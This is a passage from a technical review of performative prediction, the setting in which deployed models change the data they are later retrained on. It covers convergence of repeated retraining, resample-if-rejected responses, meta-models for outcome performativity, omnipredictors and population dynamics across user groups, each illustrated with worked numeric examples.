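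Random variation in the features can restore the overlap. If a feature follows a normal distribution and everyone shifts by the same amount, the divergence is exp(r²) − 1, where r is the shift in standard deviations. A shift of one standard deviation gives about 1.7, and a shift of three gives about 8,100. The response x + cθ can therefore satisfy the assumption when features are normally distributed, but ε stays moderate only if the shifts are small compared with the spread of the data.

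The assumption is also restrictive because it averages the difference in predictions over the base distribution. Suppose nobody has 40 credit lines before deployment, and two models differ only in the score they would give such a person. The distance between the models is zero, so the assumption requires them to lead to the same data. But if one model mistakenly gave excellent scores to people with 40 credit lines, some people might open that many to raise their scores. The assumption therefore excludes cases where people discover a loophole that nobody had used before.

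On a bounded set of cases, sensitivity in χ² implies sensitivity in the earth mover's distance. Mofakhami and colleagues show that the converse fails and that the weaker assumption would not be enough for their theorem. In their counterexample, each model is a line through the origin,

f(x) = (s/ε)x,

where s is between 1 and 3. The base distribution spreads x evenly between 0 and 3ε. After the lender deploys the model, everyone moves to the single point x = εs. The loss is lowest when the prediction is 15/4, whatever the outcome.

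If the lender refits with a new value s′, the prediction at the occupied point is (s′/ε)·εs = s′s. The best fit therefore satisfies

s′s = 15/4.

If s starts at 1.5, the next value is 2.5, since 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75. The value after that is 1.5 again, so retraining alternates between the two values forever. A stable value exists at √3.75, or about 1.94, but retraining does not converge to it.

The response looks weak when measured by the earth mover's distance. Changing s to s′ moves everyone by ε|s − s′|, while the distance between the two prediction functions is √3|s − s′|. The sensitivity is therefore below ε, which can be as small as one likes. With ε = 0.01, C = 3 and M/γ = 5.25, the ratio √(Cε)M/γ is only about 0.91. But a smaller ε also makes the lines steeper, so a tiny movement in x changes the predictions just as much as before. The χ² divergence excludes the example because the old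 and new points do not overlap.

### Resample if rejected

Mofakhami and colleagues designed a response, called resample-if-rejected, that satisfies their assumptions. Their motivating case is a user who rewrites parts of a post after a platform's filter rejects it. In the lending version, an applicant with predicted risk f(x), which lies between 0 and 1 − δ, is rejected with probability f(x) + δ. A rejected applicant is replaced by a random draw from the base distribution. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as imitation, since people copy the features of a randomly chosen person instead of working out the best change. It also ensures that the new feature values are realistic.

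In an example with δ = 0.7, half the applicants are of a riskier type and half are of a safer type. The model predicts 0.2 for the riskier type and 0 for the safer type, so it rejects them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7. Riskier applicants who pass the first time make up 5% of all applicants, and safer ones make up 15%. The remaining 80% are rejected and draw again, splitting evenly between the two types. The riskier type's share falls from 50% to 45%.

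In general, the new density is

p_f(x) = p(x)(1 − f(x) + f̄),

where f̄ is the average prediction. The constant δ has cancelled out. A higher δ makes more people draw again, but it does so equally for everyone, and redrawing at random from the base distribution reproduces the base distribution. What changes the data is the difference between an applicant's prediction and the average. Adding 0.05 to every prediction would change nothing, so in this case people respond to even less than the whole prediction function.

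δ limits the range of predictions. The factor 1 − f(x) + f̄ lies between δ and 2 − δ, so ε and C both equal 1/δ. If a default counts as 1 − δ instead of 1, squared error has M = 1 − δ and γ = 1. The ratio is then (1 − δ)/δ for a convex class and 2(1 − δ)/δ for neural networks.

| δ | Range of predictions | Possible change in a type's share | Ratio, convex class | Ratio, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
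| 0.9 | 0 to 0.1 | up to 10% | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0 to 0.3 | up to 30% | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 | up to 60% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.9 | up to 90% | 9 | 18 |

The guarantee for networks requires δ above 2/3, so it covers only responses that change the share of each type by less than a third. It also becomes looser near that limit, as the bound on the final distance to f* grows from about 5κ at δ = 0.9 to about 45κ at δ = 0.7. Predictions at δ = 0.7 range only from 0 to 0.3, so the bound is uninformative there unless κ is below about 0.007.

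The theorem is not really needed for this response. The proof holds the chance of default at given features fixed, so the best prediction for each applicant is the same after every deployment. A network flexible enough to approximate these predictions would come close to them at the first refit, for any δ. Repeated retraining matters more when the model is too simple to fit all applicants at once, because the best compromise then depends on who applies.

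### The credit simulation

The semi-synthetic experiment used the *Give Me Some Credit* data, with 11 features per applicant, and a neural network classifier with one hidden layer of six units. Rejected applicants replaced only their easily changed features, such as the number of open credit lines, with those of a randomly chosen person. Mofakhami and colleagues retrained the network with δ set to 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, stopping each time when the loss changed by less than one part in a billion between steps.

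The performative risk settled at δ = 0.7 and 0.9, as the theorem predicts. It also settled with hidden layers of 8, 16 and 32 units. The theorem makes no prediction for δ = 0.4 and 0.1, so no result there could have counted against it. The response is again simulated, so the experiment shows only that ordinary training of a small network can be accurate enough for retraining to settle.

The simulated response also differs from the one in the proof. An applicant who swaps credit lines with someone else keeps her own outcome, so the swap changes the relation between credit lines and default. The proof would still apply if the exchangeable features were independent of the others and carried no further information about default, but a lender would then have little reason to use them.

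Convergence at δ = 0.9 is also less impressive than it may sound. At least 90% of applicants swap features whatever their score, so every deployment scrambles those features almost completely and in nearly the same way. The data may be far from the base distribution, but they hardly depend on which model the lender has deployed, and retraining needs only this weak dependence to converge. Mofakhami and colleagues suggest that the network learns to rely less on the features people can change, since these no longer match the outcomes.

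### A better rate, and retraining on older data

Khorsandi and colleagues removed the constant C from the condition by measuring differences in predictions on the data after deployment:

χ²(D(h), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − h‖²_f.

The convergence proof then involves no conversion between populations, and retraining converges if √ε M/γ is below 1. The proof that a stable model exists still uses the bounded norm ratio. Any response that meets the original assumption with constant ε also meets the new one with a constant of at most Cε, so the new assumption is never harder to satisfy.

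They also state that this rate is tight, like the one for responses to parameters. To see why, suppose a lender gives everyone the same predicted default probability, 1/2 + u, and the actual probability is 1/2 + ρu, so each refit multiplies u by ρ. If ρ is 0.9 and the lender keeps its prediction between 0.49 and 0.51, then √ε is about 1.80, M is 0.51 and γ is 1, so the theorem's factor is about 0.918. Narrowing the permitted range brings this factor arbitrarily close to 0.9.

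Plain retraining discards the data from earlier deployments. Khorsandi and colleagues propose affine risk minimisers, which fit the next model to a weighted combination of past datasets whose weights sum to 1. These methods have the same stable models as plain retraining, because at a stable model all the recent datasets are alike.

For the average of the last two datasets, they report convergence for ratios up to 2/√3 (about 1.155), under a somewhat stronger sensitivity assumption. However, an arithmetic error in the derivation makes one term in the bound a quarter of the square of the largest recent change, when it should be half. With the correct value, the limit goes back to 1.

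In the example with a single prediction, suppose the lender now replaces u by ρ times the average of its last two values. If ρ is 1.1, the theorem's ratio is about 1.12, which is below the reported limit. Yet u still grows by about 7% per round, compared with 10% under plain retraining, until it reaches the edge of the permitted range. If ρ is 0.9, averaging slows convergence because older data lag behind.

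Averaging helps when ρ is negative, because a higher predicted risk then leads to fewer defaults and each refit overshoots. With ρ = −0.9, plain retraining reduces the error to 90% of its previous value each round, and averaging reduces it to about 67%. With ρ = −1.5, plain retraining diverges while averaging converges.

| Feedback ρ | Error kept per round, latest data only | Error kept per round, last two datasets |
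|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 110% | 107% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 93% |
| −0.9 | 90% | 67% |
| −1.5 | 150% | 87% |

Khorsandi and colleagues tested averaging on the same credit data and response, with δ = 0.55. At this value the ratio is 0.82 for a convex class but 1.64 for networks, so the original guarantee for networks does not apply. They repeated a 50-round retraining experiment 500 times and recorded how much a model's loss changed when the data responded to its deployment. Using the last two datasets instead of one cut this change nearly in half, especially in the early rounds. Using the last four datasets, half of all past datasets or all of them reduced it further, but each increase helped less than the one before.

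All the methods ended with about the same performative risk. Longer windows reduced the oscillations but sometimes led to higher risk along the way. The time and memory they required grew in proportion to their length. Pooled datasets also contain more cases, which reduces sampling noise, and the experiment does not separate this benefit from that of less overshooting.

A second simulation had two ride-share firms setting prices at 11 locations in Boston. Demand for a firm's rides fell as its own price rose, and the firm set its next price in proportion to the demand it had seen. This is a case of overshooting, since a high price leads to low demand and then to a low price. Across 200 runs, longer windows mostly reduced the changes in loss, but they did worse at first because they still included data from the random starting prices.

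When people respond to parameters, there is a limit to what any weighting of old data can achieve. Khorsandi and colleagues constructed problems with many parameters in which no affine risk minimiser, which trains on a weighted combination of old data, can multiply the distance to the stable model by less than εβ/(2γ) per round. This is half the factor for plain retraining.

### When people see only decisions

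Mofakhami and colleagues question their own assumption, arguing that many applications would justify going one step beyond predictions to the decisions or actions that rely on them. A loan applicant, for example, may know only that the lender turned her down. The researchers left sensitivity to decisions for future work.

The theorem does not extend to this case, because a small change in scores can reverse a decision. In resample-if-rejected, the probability of rejection rises smoothly with the score. Suppose instead that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the lender rejects everyone above 0.5. Rejected applicants still draw again from the base distribution. A second model raises nearly every score by 0.01, which pushes 1% of the base population over the cutoff.

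These newly rejected types go from 1.5 times their original share to about half of it. The χ² divergence between the two datasets is about 0.0067, while the squared distance between the models is only 0.0001, so ε must be at least 67. If the second model raises scores by 0.001 instead, the divergence falls to about 0.00067 and the squared distance to 0.000001, so ε must be at least 670. No finite ε is enough, because the divergence shrinks in proportion to the change in scores, while the assumption requires it to shrink with the square of that change.

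The problem is worse when many applicants have exactly the same score, because a tiny change can reverse the decisions about all of them at once. The data then change abruptly under any measure of distance.

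## Responses to a person's own prediction

Sudden jumps in the response cause less trouble if each person's outcome depends only on that person's own prediction. Kim and Perdomo's main example is the early-warning systems that American school districts use to estimate each pupil's chance of graduating. Schools give extra help to pupils whose estimated chance is low. The prediction cannot change a pupil's past grades and attendance, but the extra help may change whether she graduates.

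Kim and Perdomo call this outcome performativity. Features x come from a fixed distribution, the school assigns a prediction ŷ, and the outcome y is 1 with probability

p*(x, ŷ).

Here ŷ may be a probability or a decision, such as whether to flag a pupil for help. The function p* can have any shape, including a jump at a cutoff, but it must stay the same whichever model produced ŷ.

The definition combines two assumptions. Features do not change, and locality holds, meaning that one pupil's outcome does not depend on the predictions for other pupils. Either assumption can hold without the other. In resample-if-rejected, locality holds because an applicant's own score determines her chance of having to draw new features, but those draws change the features. In the navigation example, drivers' starting points and destinations stay fixed, but locality fails because one driver's outcome depends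 on the predictions for other drivers.

### What a fixed response function makes possible

The one-parameter lender from the first section satisfies both assumptions. Its default probability was 1/2 + 0.2x + 0.2θx and its prediction was ŷ = 1/2 + θx. Substituting one into the other gives

p*(x, ŷ) = 0.4 + 0.2x + 0.2ŷ.

This function does not contain the parameter θ, so a lender that knows the function can work out the effect of any model before deploying it. With θ = 1/3, for instance, the riskier group's default rate will be 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.833, the same 76.7% as before.

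The optimal model is also easier to find, because the lender can choose the best prediction for each type of applicant separately. For the riskier group, the expected squared error is 0.6 − ŷ + 0.6ŷ², which is lowest at ŷ = 5/6. This is the optimal model's prediction from the first section, and the lender can find it without trying any models on applicants.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proposes learning the response function by ordinary supervised learning. The institution uses its records to train a second model, the meta-model, to predict a person's outcome from their features and the prediction made about them. To evaluate a model it has not deployed, the institution feeds that model's predictions into the meta-model. The method requires a record of past predictions, which few public datasets include.

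Without those records, a model that predicts outcomes from features alone becomes less accurate when the deployed model changes. Suppose the average outcome is g(x) + αŷ, and let d² be the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. The change then adds α²d² to the squared error, on top of unavoidable noise. For the lender, α is 0.2, and going from θ = 0.2 to θ = 1/3 adds only about 0.0007. Tripling both α and d would multiply the added error by 81. The added error shrinks as repeated retraining converges, because successive models make nearly the same predictions.

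### Why records from one model are not enough

Suppose a school flags every pupil with low attendance and nobody else. Of the flagged pupils, 70% graduate, compared with 85% of the others. At least three explanations fit these records:

| | Low attendance, flagged | Low attendance, not flagged | High attendance, flagged | High attendance, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School records | 70% | no cases | no cases | 85% |
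| A flag adds 10 points | 70% | 60% | 95% | 85% |
| A flag has no effect | 70% | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| A flag costs 15 points, and attendance has no effect | 70% | 85% | 70% | 85% |

If the school stopped flagging pupils, the graduation rate of those with low attendance could be 60%, 70% or 85%. Records on a million more pupils would not narrow this range, because the school flags every pupil with low attendance and so has no data on how they do without a flag. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved more generally that if a deterministic model made all the predictions, and predictions affect outcomes, the records alone cannot identify the effect. To identify it, the analyst needs data in which the prediction ŷ varies among people with the same features x, or must assume something about the form of the response.

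### Three ways to recover the effect

The most dependable remedy is to randomise predictions. If the school reversed the model's flag for a random tenth of pupils, both empty columns would contain data. Comparing flagged and unflagged pupils with the same attendance would then give the effect of a flag, because only chance would determine which of them were flagged.

For numerical predictions, the records can be used to evaluate a new model if the old procedure could have given each pupil the same prediction as the new model. Some privacy methods add noise that can take any value, so every new model meets this condition. If the noise stays within narrow limits, the records support conclusions only about models whose predictions are close to the old one's.

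Randomising the decision also works if the prediction affects people only through that decision. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues thought that regulation kept lenders from assigning interest rates at random, but the Mexican credit card experiment did randomise them.

Without randomisation, the effect can still be recovered if the deployed model is overparameterised. Here this means that the model is more complex than the direct relation between features and outcome. Suppose the average outcome is x + 0.5ŷ and the deployed model predicts ŷ = x + x². The records then show an average outcome of

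1.5x + 0.5x².

If an analyst assumes that x has a linear direct effect, the x² term can come only from the prediction. The coefficient of ŷ must therefore be 0.5, which leaves 1 for x. If the deployed model were ŷ = x instead, the records would show 1.5x, and any two coefficients that add up to 1.5 would fit.

This method relies entirely on the assumption about the direct effect. If predictions had no effect and the direct relation were 1.5x + 0.5x², the records would be identical and the analyst would still report an effect of 0.5. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because modern models are often more complex than the relations they describe. But a model trained on past outcomes may have learned a curve because the direct relation is curved.

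The third method uses the jumps that occur when predictions are discrete. Suppose a school flags everyone whose attendance is below 80%. Pupils at 79% and 81% are nearly alike, but only those at 79% get the flag. If the graduation rate is 70% just below the cutoff and 60% just above it, the flag raises the rate by about 10 percentage points. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It requires every other influence on graduation to change smoothly at the cutoff.

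The comparison gives the effect only for pupils near the cutoff. To extend it to everyone, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the outcome is the sum of a smooth function of the features and a function of the prediction. Differences in outcome among pupils with the same flag then come only from their features, and the jump at the cutoff gives the effect of the flag for all pupils. If help adds 10 points at 79% attendance but 25 points at 40%, the assumption is false and the estimate will be far too low for pupils with low attendance.

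### The census simulations

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas in semi-synthetic experiments on census records of about 196,000 Californians. They fitted one linear model to people's real incomes and another to randomly shuffled incomes, so their predictions would be very different. They then simulated each outcome as the sum of a linear function of the features, α times the prediction, and noise. They trained the meta-model on data produced under the first model and tested how well it predicted outcomes under the second.

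With deterministic linear predictions, giving the meta-model the old predictions made it less accurate once the deployed model changed. It had learned that the outcome was (1 + α)ŷ, much like the explanation in the table that gives attendance no effect. A meta-model without the predictions learned the same relation in terms of the features. After the change, the meta-model with the predictions was off by the full difference between the old and new predictions, while the one without them was off by only α times that difference. At α = 0.5, using the old predictions this way therefore doubled the systematic error.

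The researchers then changed the deployed model by adding random noise to its predictions, giving it squares and products of the features, or rounding its predictions to four values. After each change, the meta-model that used predictions did as well as one trained directly on data from the new deployment.

Further simulations fixed α at 0.5 and varied how fully the conditions were met. When the direct effect was a neural network with three hidden units, including the prediction clearly helped once the deployed network had more than three. Even a little noise in the predictions was enough with 200,000 records. With 5,000 records, errors grew and became more variable as the new model moved further from the old one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend changing a deployed model in small steps, even when the effect is identifiable in principle.

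Other experiments, on the census data and the *Give Me Some Credit* data, used meta-models that could not represent the true response. With probability p, a person's outcome became whatever the model had predicted. At p = 0.5, the meta-model's accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained on the new data until the old and new predictions were no longer correlated. When p was very small, leaving the prediction out of the meta-model's inputs worked slightly better, because the meta-model fitted the prediction's accuracy as if it were an effect on the outcome.

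The simulated responses were local by construction and features never moved, so the experiments do not test whether real responses have this form.

### One predictor for many goals

A school may want accurate forecasts, more graduates or a balance between graduation and cost. These goals can conflict. If a model correctly identifies pupils who would drop out and the school then helps them graduate, the model's predictions will look wrong. If ŷ is the forecast and y is 1 for a pupil who graduates and 0 otherwise, the loss (ŷ − y)² rewards accurate forecasts, whereas 1 − y rewards graduation regardless of accuracy. Most methods for finding an optimal model require the school to choose one loss before training.

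A school that knew p* would not need to choose a loss in advance. Suppose a flag adds 10 percentage points to every pupil's chance of graduating, and the loss is 1 − y plus a penalty c for each flag. The school should flag everyone if c is 0.05 and nobody if c is 0.15. It can work out both answers from p* without new data or retraining.

The true p* may be too complicated to learn, and a plausible approximation may be useless. Kim and Perdomo give an example that could describe a tutoring programme. Let x be 1 for struggling pupils and −1 for the rest, and let ŷ be 1 for tutoring and −1 for none. The chance of graduating is 0.5 + 0.2xŷ, so tutoring raises it from 30% to 70% for struggling pupils and lowers it from 70% to 30% for the others. Suppose an analyst assigns tutoring at random and fits a logistic regression with one term for x and one for ŷ. Neither variable affects graduation on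 average, so the regression predicts 50% for everyone and gives no guidance on whom to tutor. Adding a term for xŷ would fix this, but the analyst would have to know to include it.

Kim and Perdomo therefore look for a function p̃(x, ŷ) that leads to good decisions even if it doesn't match p* for every pupil. For a given loss, the school calculates the expected loss of each possible decision under p̃ and picks the decision with the lowest. Kim and Perdomo call p̃ a performative omnipredictor if, for every loss on a chosen list, the resulting rule does nearly as well as the best rule in a comparison class. The list can include opposing losses, such as one that rewards graduation and another that rewards dropout.

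Their route to such a function is outcome indistinguishability, which requires simulated outcomes to pass for real ones in certain tests. Each test takes a decision rule and a loss, and compares the average loss on outcomes drawn from p̃ with the average loss that would result from really using the rule. The two must differ by at most ε:

- for every rule in the comparison class, combined with every loss on the list;
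- for every rule that p̃ itself recommends, combined with the loss for which p̃ recommends it.

These tests are enough to ensure that the recommended rule is at most 2ε worse than the best comparison rule. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the recommended rule has an expected loss of 0.25 under p̃. Its real loss is then at most 0.26. Every comparison rule has an expected loss of at least 0.25 under p̃, because the recommended rule minimizes that loss. Each comparison rule's real loss is therefore at least 0.24, so the recommended rule is at most 0.02 worse than the best of them.

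Kim and Perdomo's algorithm finds p̃ by first predicting 50% for every pupil under every decision. It then searches for a failed test, corrects the predictions involved and searches again. In the tutoring example, 70% of pupils graduate under the rule "tutor only struggling pupils", but the initial p̃ predicts 50%. If ε is 0.05, each correction raises the relevant predictions by five points, and four corrections bring them to 70%. Tests of the opposite rule bring the other predictions down to 30%, so the algorithm learns the pattern that the regression missed.

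Every correction brings p̃ closer to p* by at least a fixed amount, so the process must end. With two possible decisions, losses between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.05, it takes at most 800 corrections, each of which is a step of computation rather than a deployment. The size of the resulting predictor depends on how complex the losses and comparison rules are, not on how complex p* is.

The algorithm needs records from a trial that assigned decisions at random. To estimate a rule's loss, it keeps the cases in which the random decision agreed with the rule and weights them to represent all pupils. With two decisions, about half the cases agree with any rule, so one trial can evaluate very many rules. Kim and Perdomo's bound implies that about 71,000 pupils are enough to estimate the losses of a million rules under 100 loss functions to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. For a billion rules, about 93,000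 pupils would be enough.

The full algorithm needs more data, because the rules that p̃ recommends change as p̃ changes. For this algorithm, halving ε multiplies part of the bound by 16 instead of 4. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) uses random assignment to detect whether predictions affect outcomes at all, which is a simpler task.

The guarantee can also cover schools with a different mix of pupils if the designer specifies the possible differences before training. It does not cover changes in the mix that the predictions cause. Kim and Perdomo left open how to learn an omnipredictor from ordinary records, without a randomised trial.

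### Accurate forecasts without a trial

An institution whose only goal is forecasts that come true does not need a randomised trial. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) extends outcome performativity to predictions and outcomes that can take any value between 0 and 1. The response to a prediction may jump, for example when counsellors help every pupil below a cutoff, as in the Wisconsin schools discussed later.

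The method forecasts one person's outcome at a time, observes the result and adjusts. The final predictor picks one of the past prediction functions at random for each new case. Perdomo proved that its forecasts are calibrated on average, both overall and within any group on a list chosen in advance. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of people observed. For yes-or-no outcomes, choosing suitable tests also makes the predictor approximately stable under squared error.

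Calibrated forecasts can still have the highest squared error of any available. In Perdomo's example, everyone gets the same forecast p, and the chance of the outcome is p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5 and p − 0.01 otherwise, so every fixed forecast is off by 0.01. Choosing the forecast by a coin toss between 0.5 and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, because the outcome then occurs about half the time. Its squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. A forecast of 0 would make the outcome occur 1% of the time, with a squared error of 0.01.

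This difference arises because Perdomo's method checks only the forecasts it issues, so it doesn't reveal that an extreme forecast would make outcomes more predictable. Kim and Perdomo's trial shows what happens under every possible decision, which an institution needs to know to find the best one.

### When features move or people affect one another

Kim and Perdomo explicitly exclude strategic classification. An applicant deciding whether to change her features considers the score she would get with different ones, so her response depends on more than her current prediction.

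Features may also change without anyone gaming the system. A pupil's past attendance is fixed when the school scores her, but if the score leads to help that works, her attendance next year will improve. A system that scores pupils every year will then use features that its earlier predictions changed. The assumption that features stay fixed is safest for a single round of predictions from features recorded beforehand.

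Locality fails when a school has a fixed budget because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, helping one pupil may leave less help for another. Suppose help adds 10 points to a pupil's chance of graduating, but the school has only 100 places. A small trial in which every flagged pupil gets a place would correctly find a 10-point effect. Applied to 200 flagged pupils, that estimate implies 20 extra graduates, but the school could expect only 10. Whether a pupil with a given score gets a place depends on how many others have worse scores, so no single p*(x, ŷ) describes her chance of graduating under every model.

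Updating a model can also link people's outcomes. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) considers hospitals whose risk model and treatment threshold change after each new patient. One patient's data can then affect how doctors treat the next, which makes it harder to compare patients on either side of the threshold.

When a person's outcome also depends on other people's predictions, randomisation does not solve the problem and can hide it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider a case in which a person's outcome depends on her own prediction and on the average prediction for her friends. Suppose the coefficient is 0.3 for her own prediction and 0.1 for her friends' average. If friends are so alike that they always get the same prediction, records from a full deployment show a combined effect of 0.4. This is the right number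 for forecasting the effect of a new model, which would change everyone's predictions together. A trial that randomised each person's prediction separately would break the link between friends' predictions and measure only the 0.3.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) lists the absence of such interference among the causal assumptions that data sometimes cannot test. An institution that suspects interference can give the meta-model an input that summarizes other people's predictions, such as the average prediction for a pupil's friends or the number of pupils ahead of her in the queue for help. To estimate the effect of that summary, the institution needs records in which it varies separately from the pupil's own prediction.

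## Responses to a few statistics of the model's behaviour

Even when a person's outcome depends on everyone else's predictions, a single number may capture that dependence. In the navigation example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, suppose drivers leaving a concert can take the main road or a side road. The delay on the side road depends on how many drivers take it, not on which ones.

Suppose the drivers start from four car parks of equal size. A model predicts which road will be faster for each driver, and everyone follows the prediction. The side road takes 10 + 40s minutes, where s is the share of drivers sent down it.

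| Model | Car parks sent down the side road | s | Side road takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 0.25 | 20 minutes |
| B | South | 0.25 | 20 minutes |
| C | South and east | 0.50 | 30 minutes |

Models A and B send different drivers down the side road but produce the same congestion. If the data are travel times on the side road, s is the response statistic, and a company that has deployed A already knows what would happen under B. Yet locality fails. A driver from the west car park gets the same prediction under B and C, but the side road would take her ten minutes longer under C. (If the company instead recorded each driver's own trip, it would need her own prediction as well as s, because A and B put different people on each road.)

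A response can also depend only on people's own predictions without reducing to a few statistics. In the tutoring example from the previous section, 70% of pupils graduate if the school tutors only those who struggle, and 30% if it tutors only the others. The two groups are the same size, so the school tutors half its pupils either way, and the share tutored does not determine the result. If many kinds of pupils react differently, the result depends on the school's decision for every kind. Neither restriction therefore implies the other. Some responses satisfy both, such as the response to a public forecast, where everyone's own prediction is the same number.

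### Fewer derivatives to estimate

A low-dimensional statistic can greatly reduce what a lender has to learn by deploying models. Izzo and colleagues assume that the data come from a known family of distributions, such as normal distributions with a known spread. A short list of numbers μ, such as the average of each feature, then describes the data completely. In each round, μ depends on the deployed model and on its own previous value:

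μₜ = m(θₜ, μₜ₋₁).

If the lender keeps deploying the same θ, μ settles at a long-run value μ*(θ). The lender wants the model with the lowest performative risk in the long run. Izzo and colleagues' method, stateful performative gradient descent, searches for it by repeating four steps:

1. Deploy θₜ, collect data and estimate μₜ.
2. Compare recent rounds to see how μₜ changed with θₜ and with μₜ₋₁. This gives estimates of the derivatives ∂m/∂θ and ∂m/∂μ.
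3. Convert these into the long-run effect of the model, dμ*/dθ = (I − ∂m/∂μ)⁻¹ ∂m/∂θ, where I is the identity matrix (or simply 1 if μ is a single number).
4. Use this effect to calculate the slope of the long-run risk, and move θ a little way downhill. Some random noise in each move makes sure that later rounds vary θ in every direction.

For example, suppose raising a weight by 1 adds 0.5 to the average number of credit lines in the first round, and three quarters of any change carries over to the next round. The long-run effect is 0.5/(1 − 0.75) = 2 credit lines. The lender can work this out without waiting for applicants to finish adjusting.

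With a large model, the second step becomes expensive because m has an input for every parameter. Izzo and colleagues therefore consider responses of the form

m(θ, μ) = m̄(s(θ, μ), μ),

where s is a short list of statistics with a known formula. It might be the average score θ·μ of a linear model, for instance. By the chain rule,

∂m/∂θ = (∂m̄/∂s)(∂s/∂θ).

The lender can calculate ∂s/∂θ from the formula, so it needs data only to estimate how μ depends on s and on the previous value of μ.

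If the model has 10,000 weights, μ has two numbers and s has one, then m has 10,002 inputs and m̄ has 3. Each input can affect both numbers in μ, so the lender has to estimate 20,004 derivatives for m but only 6 for m̄. Even with perfect measurements, it needs at least one comparison between rounds for each input, so at least 10,003 rounds for m and 4 for m̄.

Only one of Izzo and colleagues' experiments uses such a statistic. In this simulation, s is θ·μ and the average of the features in the next round is (1 − s)μ₀, where μ₀ is fixed. A high average score in one round therefore leads to lower feature values in the next. If θ·μ₀ is 0.5, the average goes from μ₀ to 0.5μ₀, 0.75μ₀ and 0.625μ₀, and settles at two thirds of μ₀. The method found the optimal model with or without using s, but converged faster when it used s. The paper shows this difference as curves without quantifying it.

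The other simulations let the response depend on all the parameters, but their models had only two or five. With five parameters, the method came close to the optimum in 50 deployments, even when the data took 64 rounds to complete 99% of their response. In a spam simulation with two parameters, it found the optimum in six deployments, while retraining by gradient steps ended with a loss about 10% higher. These results show that the method can handle slow responses, but the simulations didn't test the saving for a model with thousands of weights, or whether real people respond to a statistic that the lender can write down in advance.

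### Accuracy for each group of users

A model's accuracy for different groups may determine who keeps using it. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, the people within each group stay the same, but the groups' shares of the population change. Groups that get more accurate predictions tend to grow, perhaps because satisfied users invite their friends, while the others tend to shrink. With two groups, the next population depends only on the model's accuracy on each group and the current share of one group, however large the model is.

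Accuracy treats all errors alike. A lender's model that wrongly rejects 10% of a group is as accurate for that group as one that wrongly accepts 10% of it. If people respond only to accuracy, both models must have the same effect on who applies, even though people who were wrongly rejected have more reason to leave.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for group A and 80% of the time for group B, and that the groups start out equal in size. If each group grows in proportion to the model's accuracy on it, A's share rises to about 53% after one round and 91% after twenty. Overall accuracy rises from 85% to about 89%, although the model is unchanged, because the people it served less well have left. The paper proves that if the operator never retrains, the group with the highest initial accuracy eventually makes up nearly all of the population.

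Retraining can change which group survives, but perfect retraining does not let both survive in a stable way. To see why, let p be A's share, and let a and b be a model's accuracy on A and B. Its overall accuracy is

pa + (1 − p)b,

which is a straight line in p with slope a − b. The best model at each p lies on the highest of these lines, and together the highest lines form a convex curve. A grows when the slope is positive and shrinks when it is negative, so the population always moves uphill. A convex curve has its peaks at the ends, where only one group remains. The groups can balance at the bottom of the curve, but a small disturbance will tip the population towards one end.

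The proof assumes that the operator always finds the most accurate model in its class. Ordinary training methods can fail to find that model in ways that help groups coexist. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training example, including any mistake in it. If each group's labels have fewer mistakes for the cases that are common in the other group, growth in one group helps the other group more than the one that grew, and a mixed population can be stable.

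In a simulation with handwritten digits, four fifths of the digits in group A were even and four fifths of those in group B were odd. The researchers mislabelled a fifth of the even digits in group A and a fifth of the odd digits in group B, which limited accuracy to 84%. A neural network that had largely memorised its training data led to a stable mixture with 80.4% accuracy.

In another simulation, one group consisted of ordinary photographs and the other of their mirror images. A network trained on an equal mixture reached 93.5% accuracy, compared with 92.6% when only one group remained, but the mixture was unstable. The operator can stabilise such a mixture by training as if the population had strayed in the opposite direction. If A's share has grown from 50% to 55%, the operator trains as if it were 45%, giving A's examples a weight of 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and B's a weight of 0.55/0.45,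 or about 1.22. (The paper's printed formula inverts these ratios.) In the simulation, this kept both groups in the population. Both experiments used real images but simulated how the groups grew and shrank.

### The distribution of people's actions

A predictive model may also affect the data only by changing how many people take a particular action. *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (Bracale, Maity and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury's 1993 model of the labour market. An employer hires everyone whose test score exceeds a cutoff θ. Workers can pay for training that makes them skilled, at a cost that varies from worker to worker. A worker trains if the increase in her chance of being hired, multiplied by the wage, exceeds her cost.

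Suppose a skilled worker passes the test with probability 1 − θ² and an unskilled worker with probability (1 − θ)².

| Cutoff θ | Skilled workers hired | Unskilled workers hired | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 64% | 32 points |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| 0.8 | 36% | 4% | 32 points |

Training adds little to a worker's chance of being hired when the employer hires nearly everyone or hardly anyone. Cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.8 give workers the same incentive to train, so the share of skilled workers and the distribution of test scores are the same at both. If the wage is 1 and training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 32% of workers train at either cutoff. An employer that has tried a cutoff of 0.2 can therefore predict how many workers will train at 0.8.

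In general, Bracale and colleagues assume that

D(θ) = D_A(θ) × D(X, Y | A),

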